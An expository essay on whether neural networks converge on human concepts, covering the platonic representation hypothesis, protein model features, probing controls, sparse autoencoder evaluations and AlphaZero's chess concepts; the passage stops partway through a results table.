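Here f(xᵢ) is the list of activations for input xᵢ, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Two networks can have the same kernel even if no unit in one matches a unit in the other. The hypothesis is that networks' kernels become more alike as the networks grow and train on more varied data and tasks, even if one network trains on images and another on text. The networks would converge on a statistical model of the reality that produces both kinds of data.

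Huh and colleagues' platonic hypothesis excludes networks built for one narrow purpose, such as predicting protein structure, because they may find shortcuts that are useless elsewhere. AlphaZero's chess network is also highly specialised, so its human concepts would support the task explanation without directly testing the platonic hypothesis.

### Why they might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons. First, each additional task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell day from night can use average brightness, but one that must also count animals and judge distances needs to represent much more of the picture. Second, larger networks can represent more functions, so they are more likely to come close to the best solution, if there is one. Third, training tends to favour simple solutions, which may keep large networks from learning needlessly complicated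 ones.

They also work through an idealised world made up of separate events. In this world, a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. It does best when the similarity of two representations reflects how much more often the events occur together than chance would predict:

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

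If dogs and leads each appear in 1% of observations and appear together in 0.1%, they occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, and the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. These probabilities depend on the events, not on the format used to record them. If every event corresponded to exactly one image and one text, networks trained on images and networks trained on text would arrive at the same kernel.

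Real images and texts do not match one to one. Many photographs fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and no photograph fully conveys a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues therefore suggest that two networks may form similar representations only to the extent that their inputs contain the same information.

One test of this idea used colour. Language models represented colour words in roughly the same arrangement as colours have in human perception. A calculation based on which colours occur together in photographs produced a similar arrangement. The result from text could reflect how the people who wrote it see colour. Human eyesight is a less likely explanation for the result from photographs, since the calculation used pixels and no colour names. It may still have had some influence, because people designed digital colour formats to suit human eyes.

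Different evidence would count against each version of the claim. It would count against natural abstractions if a network predicted photographs as well as people do, but nobody could recover "dog" from its activations by any method. Universality would be doubtful if equally good networks regularly solved the same task with unrelated features. The platonic hypothesis would be wrong if broadly capable networks stopped becoming more alike, or if their similarity disappeared once they no longer shared data.

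### Objects in networks trained on scene labels

A network trained on labelled data can still provide some evidence if it forms concepts that its labels don't name. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) compared two networks of the same design. One learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The other learned ImageNet's object categories.

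For each unit, the team showed online workers the image regions from the 60 pictures that activated it most. The workers described the common theme in their own words and marked pictures that didn't fit it. The team counted only units for which more than 75% of the pictures fit the theme, which was about 60% of the units in each layer. The scene network had more units for whole objects than the object network did, although its labels didn't include the names or locations of objects.

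Zhou and colleagues also looked for the objects that the scene network relied on. They took photographs with labelled objects and repeatedly removed the object whose loss least reduced the network's score for the correct scene, until the network misclassified the scene. The bed remained in 87% of the reduced bedroom pictures, but a window remained in only 21%. The bookcase remained in 96% of the reduced bookshop pictures.

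The likely explanation is that beds are good evidence of bedrooms, so detecting them is a useful intermediate step. Similarly, to recognise the invented category "blick", a network would probably have to detect teapots and bicycles separately, though no label distinguishes them.

**Are the categories independent of people?** López-Rubio argues in *Throwing light on black boxes* that such categories are not human-made because nobody gave the network any information about them. This goes too far, because the label "bedroom" carries information about beds. If people had labelled the same photographs by time of day, a bed detector might have been of little use. People also chose the photographs, and beds are usually large and easy to see in them. The experiment rules out that the network contains "bed" because someone labelled beds, but people may still have influenced it indirectly through the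 scene labels or the choice of photographs.

López-Rubio also describes later work on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic pictures. Some of their units correspond to objects such as doors and trees, again without object labels, though the training pictures still came from human collections of scenes. He also cites evidence that networks with some other designs learn to recognise or generate scenes without forming such categories. If so, the task makes the concepts useful but not unavoidable.

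Researchers also disagree about whether the units detect objects. Judging a unit by the 60 pictures it responds to most strongly can make it seem more reliable than it is. If all 60 showed lamps, the unit would get a perfect score even if it missed most other lamps and responded to many chairs. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, measured units' responses to 721,536 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly. The most selective units missed many examples of their category, responded to many other things, or both. The same was true of supposed object detectors in two newer designs, trained on objects or scenes. These results count against the claim that single units detect objects, but not against claims about whole layers.

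### Fine distinctions from coarse labels

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What Makes ImageNet Good for Transfer Learning?*, tested the effect of labels more directly by making them coarser. They used the WordNet hierarchy to merge ImageNet's 1,000 categories into as few as 127, and trained networks to predict only the broader ones. They then gave each test photograph the original, finer category of its nearest neighbour in the network's activations. The categories assigned this way were fairly accurate, though less so than with a network trained on all 1,000.

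The training did not reward the network for separating two breeds that shared a label. If it separated them anyway, visible differences such as coat and shape explain this better than the labels do. The labels still mattered, since training on the finer ones gave better results.

However, the photographs came from searches for the finer categories. The collection therefore contained many typical pictures of each breed and few of mixed-breed dogs, which may have made the breeds easier to separate. Breeds also differ in colour, so a network may separate them to some extent without any learning. Testing an untrained network would show how much of the separation arises this way.

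### Proteins, which no person wrote

Proteins allow a test with much less human influence on the training data. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and there are 20 standard types, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in missing letters from the rest of the string. People choose which organisms to sequence, but evolution produced the sequences.

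Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, studied a small version of the protein model ESM-2, with 8 million weights. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations of a layer's 320 units as a few active features from a learned dictionary of more than 10,000. Neither the model nor the autoencoders were trained on biological labels. Simon and Zou then compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts annotate proteins with details such as binding sites and structural regions.

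Their score was F1, which combines precision (the share of a feature's responses that fall on the concept) and recall (the share of the concept that the feature finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature counted as a match if its F1 was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

| What Simon and Zou tested | Most matching units or features in a layer | Distinct concepts matched |
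|---|---|---|
| Single units of the trained model | 46 | 15 |
| Sparse autoencoder features of the trained model | 2,548 | 143 |
| Sparse autoencoder features of a model with shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that these matches depend on the network's training. With the network's weights shuffled, the autoencoder still found hundreds of features for individual amino acids, which are directly visible in the input, but none for the biological concepts.

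Simon and Zou measured recall generously. They calculated precision for each amino acid but recall for each annotated region, so a feature could get full credit for responding to a small part of a region. One feature responded to only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase region, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall per amino acid was 0.011, which would give an F1 of about 0.02. Under their rule, its recall and F1 were both 1. The rule is reasonable for testing whether a feature identifies the right kind of region, but not whether it marks the region's extent.

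*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared ESM-2 models with 8 million and 3 billion weights on 476 Swiss-Prot concepts. The larger model had matching features for 233 of them, while the smaller one did for 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. This fits the idea that more capable learners come closer to the same concepts. But the counts depend on the method, since Simon and Zou found up to 143 concepts in a model of the smaller size.

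Attention weights in transformers provide similar evidence. These weights determine how strongly each position draws on other positions. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that in some protein models, up to 63% of high-confidence attention weights connected amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The models received only amino acid sequences, but these contain traces of the folded shape because amino acids that touch often change together during evolution.

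*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for a much larger protein model, with 6 billion weights. Agents based on GPT-5 wrote a biological description of every feature. These descriptions are weaker evidence than matches with existing annotations, because a language model can write a plausible description of almost any pattern.

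The protein results are hard to explain by human data, since no one taught the model what a binding site is. The measurement explanation is more plausible. Biologists base some Swiss-Prot annotations on similarities between sequences, so some of the match may arise because the annotations and the network both pick up the same recurring patterns. But that would still mean that people and the network had found the same patterns in nature. Biologists also developed these concepts to describe proteins, so the result is weaker evidence about concepts that depend on human purposes, such as "furniture". Even for proteins, fewer than 20% of the features matched a Swiss-Prot concept.

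### How similar are the networks?

The protein studies compare networks with human annotations, whereas the platonic hypothesis is about agreement between networks. Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. They then compared vision networks with language models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they listed the 10 images nearest to the image in the vision network and the 10 captions nearest to the caption in the language model, and counted how many pairs were on both lists. The score is the average overlap:

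score = average of (number of shared neighbours / k), where k = 10

Better language models had higher scores, but the highest was only 0.16. This means about 1.6 of the 10 neighbours were the same, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence came from how it was measured. Some similarity scores rise with the number of activations per layer, even when two representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. Both effects can make bigger networks seem more alike than they are.

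Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the images and captions so that they no longer matched, then measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. The correction also covered the choice of the best layers. For a common measure that compares all pairwise similarities at once, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that networks also agree on the links that connect a whole collection, but that this agreement also weakened when the distances had to match.

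This matters because Huh and colleagues' mathematical model predicts that whole kernels match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that matching kernels imply matching distances, which the shared-neighbour score does not test.

**Larger collections.** *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, two networks may choose the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. In a larger collection, a vision network may choose a car in the same pose, while a language model chooses a caption about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million, the score for 10 neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so size alone does not explain the fall.

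Agreement between images and text stayed stable as the collection grew when the number of neighbours was set to 1% of its size. The networks therefore shared broad groups but not the details within them. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) found the same pattern with four similarity measures: the arrangement of clusters matched much more closely between vision and language models than the arrangement of inputs within a cluster.

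Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models did not continue the original trend on four tests of reasoning and knowledge. The old trend line predicted the new scores worse than guessing their average would have (r² between −1.75 and −0.58). The trend partly continued for two measures closer to next-word prediction (r² of 0.30 and 0.49).

These results are a bigger problem for the platonic hypothesis than for the task explanation. A shared model of reality should include fine details, but the agreement that survived is about broad categories such as "dog" and "car". However, Koepke and colleagues note that overlapping internet data should also produce such agreement.

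Philosophers have raised separate objections. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot settle what a representation is about. If dogs and leads nearly always appear together, a similarity score can't show whether two networks share the concept "dog" or the concept "dog or lead". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks trained on different kinds of data agree, but says there is no reason to call what they converge on "reality". It argues that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it.

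### Whether the networks are independent witnesses

Agreement between networks is good evidence about the world only if it doesn't come from a common source. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, using pairs of small networks of the same design. The two networks in a pair were generally more alike when they had a larger share of their training examples in common.

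They also created images that each had a shape, a digit and a colour. They trained pairs of networks on the same images, but the labels could differ. At one extreme, one network learned to name shapes and the other digits. At the other, both learned to name the full combination, out of 800 possibilities. The more the labels had in common, the more similar the networks became.

Li and colleagues take this to support the idea that shared tasks produce convergence. It also supports the human-data explanation, because the tasks differed only in the labels people had chosen. The experiment shows that both data and targets can make networks alike, but it doesn't measure how much each contributes in today's much larger models.

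Shared design is another source of similarity between networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training, and concludes that the remaining similarity comes from shared design and shared data, not a common model of reality. The high score before training is a good reason to include untrained networks as a baseline. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the two scores, because training could replace one kind of similarity with another. Untrained networks may be alike because they change their inputs little, and trained ones because they have learned some of the same distinctions.

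*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that large models cannot be trained on completely independent data, and that it is still an open question how to separate the effect of shared data from the effect of a shared world. It argues that comparing vision models with language models reduces the problem, because pictures and text overlap little.

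People photograph dogs and write about dogs for many of the same reasons, so a vision network and a language model may represent dogs similarly partly because both trained on what people find interesting. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that resemble human intelligence, which could also make networks more human-like than they need to be. The protein models are better evidence that concepts need not depend on human interests, because evolution did not select sequences for their interest to biologists. AlphaZero is also good evidence, since it generated its own games.

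## The case that the measuring method supplies the concepts

Even a high score for AlphaZero would be weak evidence if the measuring method could produce it by itself. The input may already contain the concept in a readable form, or a large probe may learn to compute the concept itself. An untrained network also turns its input into thousands of new numbers, some of which will by chance be useful for predicting the concept.

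### What every layer already contains

Information theory measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. For a concept C and a layer's activations Z, this mutual information is

I(C; Z) = H(C) − H(C | Z)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the concept before anyone looks at the activations, and H(C | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a yes/no concept that is true half the time, H(C) is 1 bit. A concept is a function of the input X, so knowing X removes all the uncertainty, and I(C; X) is the full 1 bit.

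The data-processing inequality says that calculation can preserve or destroy information but never add any. If a network computes layer Z₁ from the input and layer Z₂ from Z₁, then

I(C; X) ≥ I(C; Z₁) ≥ I(C; Z₂)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew an awkward conclusion from this for language networks such as BERT. Let S be a sentence, T a grammatical label and Z the network's activations. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, one could in principle work out the sentence from them. The inequality then applies in both directions:

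I(T; S) ≥ I(T; Z) ≥ I(T; S)

So the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. This argument doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to an untrained network that gives different sentences different activations. A perfect probe would score the same on the trained and untrained networks, because its score would measure a property of the language rather than of the network.

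Real probes are imperfect, so their scores reflect how easy a concept is to extract. This depends on how powerful the probe is, so researchers need controls to tell how much of a score is due to the network and how much to the probe.

### The raw input and random targets

The simplest control is to train the same probe on the network's input. McGrath and colleagues did this with AlphaZero's input grids, and found that they could predict the number of pieces each side has as easily from the grids as from any layer.

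A score well above the raw-input score shows that the same probe could not have read the concept from the input grids, but it doesn't show that the network had to learn anything. Even before training, the probe has more numbers to choose from in AlphaZero's layers, which have 16,384 activations each, than in its input, which has 8 × 8 × 119 = 7,616 numbers.

The penalty on the probe's weights can also create a gap. The difference between the two sides' piece counts became predictable only after training, although a weighted sum of the grids can compute it exactly, with +1 for each of one side's pieces and -1 for each of the other's. McGrath and colleagues explain that their penalty forces the probe to use only a limited part of the input. The trained network had apparently put the difference into a more compact form, which is a real change but doesn't show that training made an unreadable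 concept readable.

Pimentel and colleagues ran a similar comparison for language. They tried to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from BERT's activations and from fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. In English, uncertainty about the part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, a difference of only 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages, BERT did no better than fastText. Most words have one usual part of speech, so the word alone is nearly enough to predict it.

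McGrath and colleagues also trained probes to predict a random number assigned to each chess position. This control shows whether a probe is just separating arbitrary points, and it would reveal mistakes such as putting the same position in both the training and test sets. But it can't detect a probe that computes king safety itself. The random numbers are unrelated to the positions, so even a powerful probe can't predict them for new positions.

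### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed meaningless labels that a probe can learn. They gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so if "dog" was labelled a verb, it was a verb in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task because the labels are random. But most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe can do well by identifying each word and memorising its label.

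They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a large probe correctly predicts whether the king is safe in 92% of balanced chess positions (the figures here are invented). As a control, the researcher lists the possible arrangements of the king and the pawns in front of it, and tosses a coin once for each arrangement to label every position that has it "yes" or "no". If the probe gets 85% of these labels right on new positions, its selectivity is 92 − 85 = 7 percentage points. A linear probe with 90% on the real concept and 60% on the control would have a selectivity of 30 points, which is more convincing despite the lower accuracy.

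Selectivity is low because a probe this powerful can reach 85% on meaningless labels, so its 92% on the real concept is weak evidence that the network represents king safety. The 7-point gap doesn't measure how much the network contributed to the 92%, though, since the probe may have used a genuine representation of king safety for the real concept and memorised only the control labels.

Hewitt and Liang tested two probes on ELMo, a network trained to predict words in text. One was linear, and the other was a small neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. Hewitt and Liang also replaced ELMo's upper layers with untrained ones but kept its trained word vectors.

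| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Neural probe: accuracy | Neural probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers on trained word vectors | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

On ELMo's first layer, the two probes were almost equally accurate on real labels, but the neural probe got 92.8% of the random labels right and the linear one 71.2%. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised the neural probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

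Pimentel and colleagues object to using selectivity as a reason to prefer weaker probes. They argue that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of how much information a layer contains. They add that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, and ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising when memory is part of knowing a language.

The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. The neural probe often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it had combined two clues, the final "s" and the signs of a proper name, into a category of its own. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the neural probe still made fewer errors overall, so weaker probes are more likely to mislead. Much of the dispute disappears once the question is clear, because a strong probe is better for measuring whether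 information is present, and a weak probe is better for finding out what a network has made easy to read. The data-processing inequality, however, limits what measuring the presence of information can reveal.

A further problem is that high accuracy on a control task may come partly from the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that prompts a language model for the labels. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective in the study. Other tests in the study pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe contributes to accuracy on random labels. Hewitt and Liang's results also show the network's influence, since the same linear probe was more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first. They suggest that individual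 words are harder to identify from the second layer.

High selectivity can be misleading too, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. The linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 points on ELMo's untrained layers, so either the trained word vectors below them or the random mixing of neighbouring words must have been enough to produce that score.

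A control task also has to offer the same shortcut that a probe could use on the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning lead to success when transplanted. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. One control therefore gave all states at the same point a single random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same point. All 50 probes for the main results did better than their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

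Chess positions and photographs rarely repeat, so they have no obvious equivalent of a word that keeps the same random label each time it appears. Researchers have to invent one, such as the pawn arrangements above or the shuffled boards used as a control in research on the board game Hex.

### Untrained networks

An untrained network is a stricter baseline than the raw input, because it has the same design and the same number of activations as the trained one. It can also make some concepts easier to read. Let x₁ be 1 if there is a rook on d1 and x₂ be 1 if there is a queen on d8. No weighted sum of the two can respond only when both pieces are there. But suppose one unit in an untrained network happens to compute

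max(0, 0.9x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 1)

The unit outputs 0.7 when both pieces are present and 0 otherwise, though nobody trained it to detect this combination. Among thousands of random units, many will respond to some combination of inputs, and a probe can select the useful ones and add up their outputs.

In ELMo, a linear probe was about as accurate on the untrained layers (96.3%) as on the trained second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was much higher on the trained layer (31.4, compared with 20.6). Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relied much less on identifying individual words in the trained layer, and so must have used something the network had learned. Similar accuracy on an untrained network therefore doesn't prove that the trained network lacks a concept.

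If a probe does clearly better on a trained network than on an untrained one or on the raw input, the network's design and the input are not enough to explain the result. The concept could still have come from either human data or the task, and the probe may have detected something that merely tends to accompany the concept.

### Counting the effort

Pimentel and colleagues recommended that researchers define "ease of extraction" more rigorously. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had just proposed a way to measure it. In their set-up, Alice knows the concept's value for every input, while Bob has only the network's activations. Alice has to send Bob the values in as few bits as possible, and can use a probe to shorten the message. If the probe gives the correct value a probability of p, sending it takes −log₂ p bits. That is 0.15 bits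 for a probability of 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5 and 3.3 bits for 0.1.

Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message must cover its cost as well:

description length = bits for the probe + bits for the labels given the probe

A probe that memorises thousands of words needs many bits to describe. Voita and Titov also used a version in which Alice never sends the probe. She sends a small batch of labels, both sides train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to send the next batch in fewer bits. They repeat this with more and more data. The total message is short if the probe needs only a few examples to learn the concept.

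On ELMo's word vectors, a neural probe predicted 93.7% of the real part-of-speech labels correctly and 96.3% of the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. The description length was shorter for the real labels, as expected, at 163 kilobits against 267 for the random ones. In the first layer above the word vectors, the gap widened to 85 kilobits against 470. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy on the word vectors put the real and random labels in the wrong order for eight, while description length put them in the right order for all ten.

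Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above the word vectors. On a larger part-of-speech test, the first layer's accuracy was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones. Encoding the labels with the batch method took 462 kilobits given the word vectors alone, 294 given the random layer and 192 given the trained one. Training made the concept easier to learn, but random mixing alone also made a large difference.

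Description length therefore distinguishes real labels from meaningless ones better than accuracy does, and it needs less tuning. It still depends on the kinds of probe that researchers allow and on the labels they choose. A short description shows that a concept is easy to learn from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the network learned that concept from human labels.

### A different set of photographs, a different conclusion

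None of these controls addresses the choice of test inputs. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many neurons got different names when tested on a different set of labelled photographs. This was usually not because the neurons responded to both concepts, they found, since the concept named using one set mostly fell below the usual cut-off for a match in the other.

The team also tried to explain the scene classifier's predictions as weighted sums of the concepts in each photograph. For "cornfield", the explanation from one set used field, plant, sky and streetlight, while the explanation from the other used tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard. Someone asking whether the network connects dogs with cornfields would get opposite answers from the two sets, even though the network had not changed.

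When networks trained with and without human labels are compared, one may seem to have more human concepts because the test photographs more closely resemble its training data. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend test data similar to what the network trained on, but one test set can't meet that condition for two networks with different training data. Repeating the comparison on several test sets would at least show whether the ranking is stable.

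They also found that many concepts were harder to learn than the scenes they were supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to recognise than a bathroom. This makes it doubtful that the network recognises bathrooms by first finding these objects. But the comparison is uneven, because the scene network had trained directly on scene labels, while the team measured how hard the concepts were to learn with linear classifiers on the activations of a different network, trained on ImageNet.

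### Methods that need no concept labels

A sparse autoencoder might seem to avoid these problems, because researchers train it without concept labels. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network can represent more features than it has activations by giving each feature its own direction. A layer's activations x would then be a sum of a few of these directions:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ, with most of the a's equal to zero

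The autoencoder tries to recover the directions. Its encoder computes a strength for each feature in its dictionary, and its decoder uses these strengths to rebuild the activations:

z = max(0, Ax + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

The matrix A, the directions d₁ to dₘ and the constants b and c all come from training, which minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises features for being active. A larger λ leaves fewer active features. Some newer designs, such as TopK, instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input.

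The result is a list of unnamed features, and naming them brings human concepts back in. A dictionary may have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually get a language model to name them. The model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "words about deadlines". A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages. The accuracy of these predictions is the automated interpretability score.

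**Random networks.** In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether this score depends on anything the network has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on the same models with random weights. The scores were similar in many cases, especially for the larger models. But they fell to about chance when the team replaced every word's vector with fresh random noise each time the word appeared.

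That last result suggests that much of the structure was already in the text. Suppose a word's vector is x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

A random layer changes the directions, but the same few features are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers can also make their inputs look sparser, and left open which effect matters more. A feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about days.

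**Random autoencoders.** In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but made parts of the autoencoder random. One baseline had fixed random decoder directions, and another had fixed random encoder weights. A third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, let the decoder directions move only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more.

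The main tests used a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, and dictionaries of 73,728 features.

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Sparse probing picks the one feature that best separates examples with a concept from those without it, then measures how well that feature predicts the concept. With 73,728 candidate features, some will fit by chance. Causal editing swaps features, such as those for Paris and Tokyo, and checks whether the model's output changes for the city's country but not for other facts about the city.

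Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. The autoencoders had the right dictionary size and the right number of active features. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction was therefore not a reliable sign of finding the directions. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. In an easier test where all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, which shows that the directions were recoverable there, but the other three designs still failed.

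### What defenders can say

Although partly random, the soft-frozen baseline had considerable room to learn. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a target at right angles to that point. The table also combines scores from different baselines. The sparse probing score comes from fixed decoder directions, while the soft-frozen baseline scored only 0.66 on that measure. With fixed decoder directions, causal editing fell to about 0.55. Across several models and layers, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, even with only three training runs each.

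The language model in these tests was always fully trained, too, so the results cast doubt on whether an autoencoder's features are the network's own units of calculation, but not on whether the network has learned the concepts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

Other methods may do better than sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a network built so that researchers know its true feature directions. Transcoders, which are trained to predict a layer's output from its input instead of only reconstructing its activations, matched those directions with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher than that of sparse autoencoders.

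Whether features are reproducible is separate from whether they score well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the large run, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. They cite work with a milder interpretation, in which unstable features carry little information and belong to groups that reappear from run to run. If so, the autoencoders may be finding the same space but dividing it up differently.

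The best reply to the random-network result is that some features clearly need learned computation, even if this doesn't show in average scores. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract. In random networks, features at every depth responded to only one or a few words. The interpretability score did not count this difference in the trained networks' favour, because single-word features are the easiest to describe.

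Comparing features with specific concepts can also distinguish trained networks from random ones where average scores fail to. In Simon and Zou's protein study, features matched biological concepts only when the model had its trained weights. Heap and colleagues cite a similar result for chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that random networks may do unusually well on language because a concept there often comes with its own rare word, such as "serendipitous". A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, has no such marker, so a network has to compute it from the positions of the pieces.

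## Do human chess concepts appear in a network that never saw a human game?

AlphaZero trained without human games, captions or category labels. If the human concepts in earlier networks came only from such data, probes for human chess concepts in AlphaZero should mostly fail. McGrath and colleagues also had saved copies of the network from every stage of training, starting with its random initial weights, so they could compare the finished network with earlier versions.

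### A million steps of self-play

AlphaZero's first million training positions came from essentially random games because the network guiding the search had not yet learned anything. Before each move, the search ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue. To vary the games, the program added random noise to the network's move probabilities and often chose early moves at random, giving better odds to those the search had explored most.

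Each training step adjusted the weights using 4,096 positions from the most recent million. Every 1,000 steps, the updated network replaced the one generating games. Training lasted 1 million steps.

Each of the network's 20 layers is a residual block, which adds the result of a new calculation to the activations it receives:

z_new = max(0, z_old + g(z_old))

Here g is the block's own calculation. A block can pass information on unchanged by adding nothing to it, so later blocks can keep what earlier ones computed. The calculation combines information only from nearby squares, so the network needs several blocks to work out a bishop's attack across the whole board.

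### The concepts and the controls

The team took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8. They are variants of 13 basic scores, such as mobility, threats and the total evaluation, which Stockfish calculates for each side and for different phases of the game. Its king safety score, for example, depends on the number and type of pieces attacking the squares around the king and on how well the king's own pawns shelter it. The 116 concepts that the team programmed are mostly more specific and include forks (one piece attacking two others), pins (a piece that can't move without exposing its king) and many features of the pawn structure.

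For every concept, block and saved copy of the network, the researchers trained a new probe on the block's activations. They used the same positions and training method each time, so any difference between two scores for a concept had to come from the network.

One of the preprint's two controls uses the raw input, and the other uses random numbers as targets. The results also include the untrained network at step 0, which the journal version counts as a further baseline.

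### What the probes found

For many concepts, the scores were low on the raw input and on the untrained network. They stayed low until about training step 32,000 and then rose quickly. Within the trained network, they typically increased over the first 10 blocks and then levelled off. The scores for random numbers were zero everywhere.

The probe for Stockfish's total score had a very low r² at first. Its r² began to climb substantially after step 16,000, was above 0.75 from block 10 onwards after 64,000 steps, and levelled off around step 128,000.

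| Concept | What it measures | Result in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish 8's overall evaluation | r² above 0.75 from block 10 |
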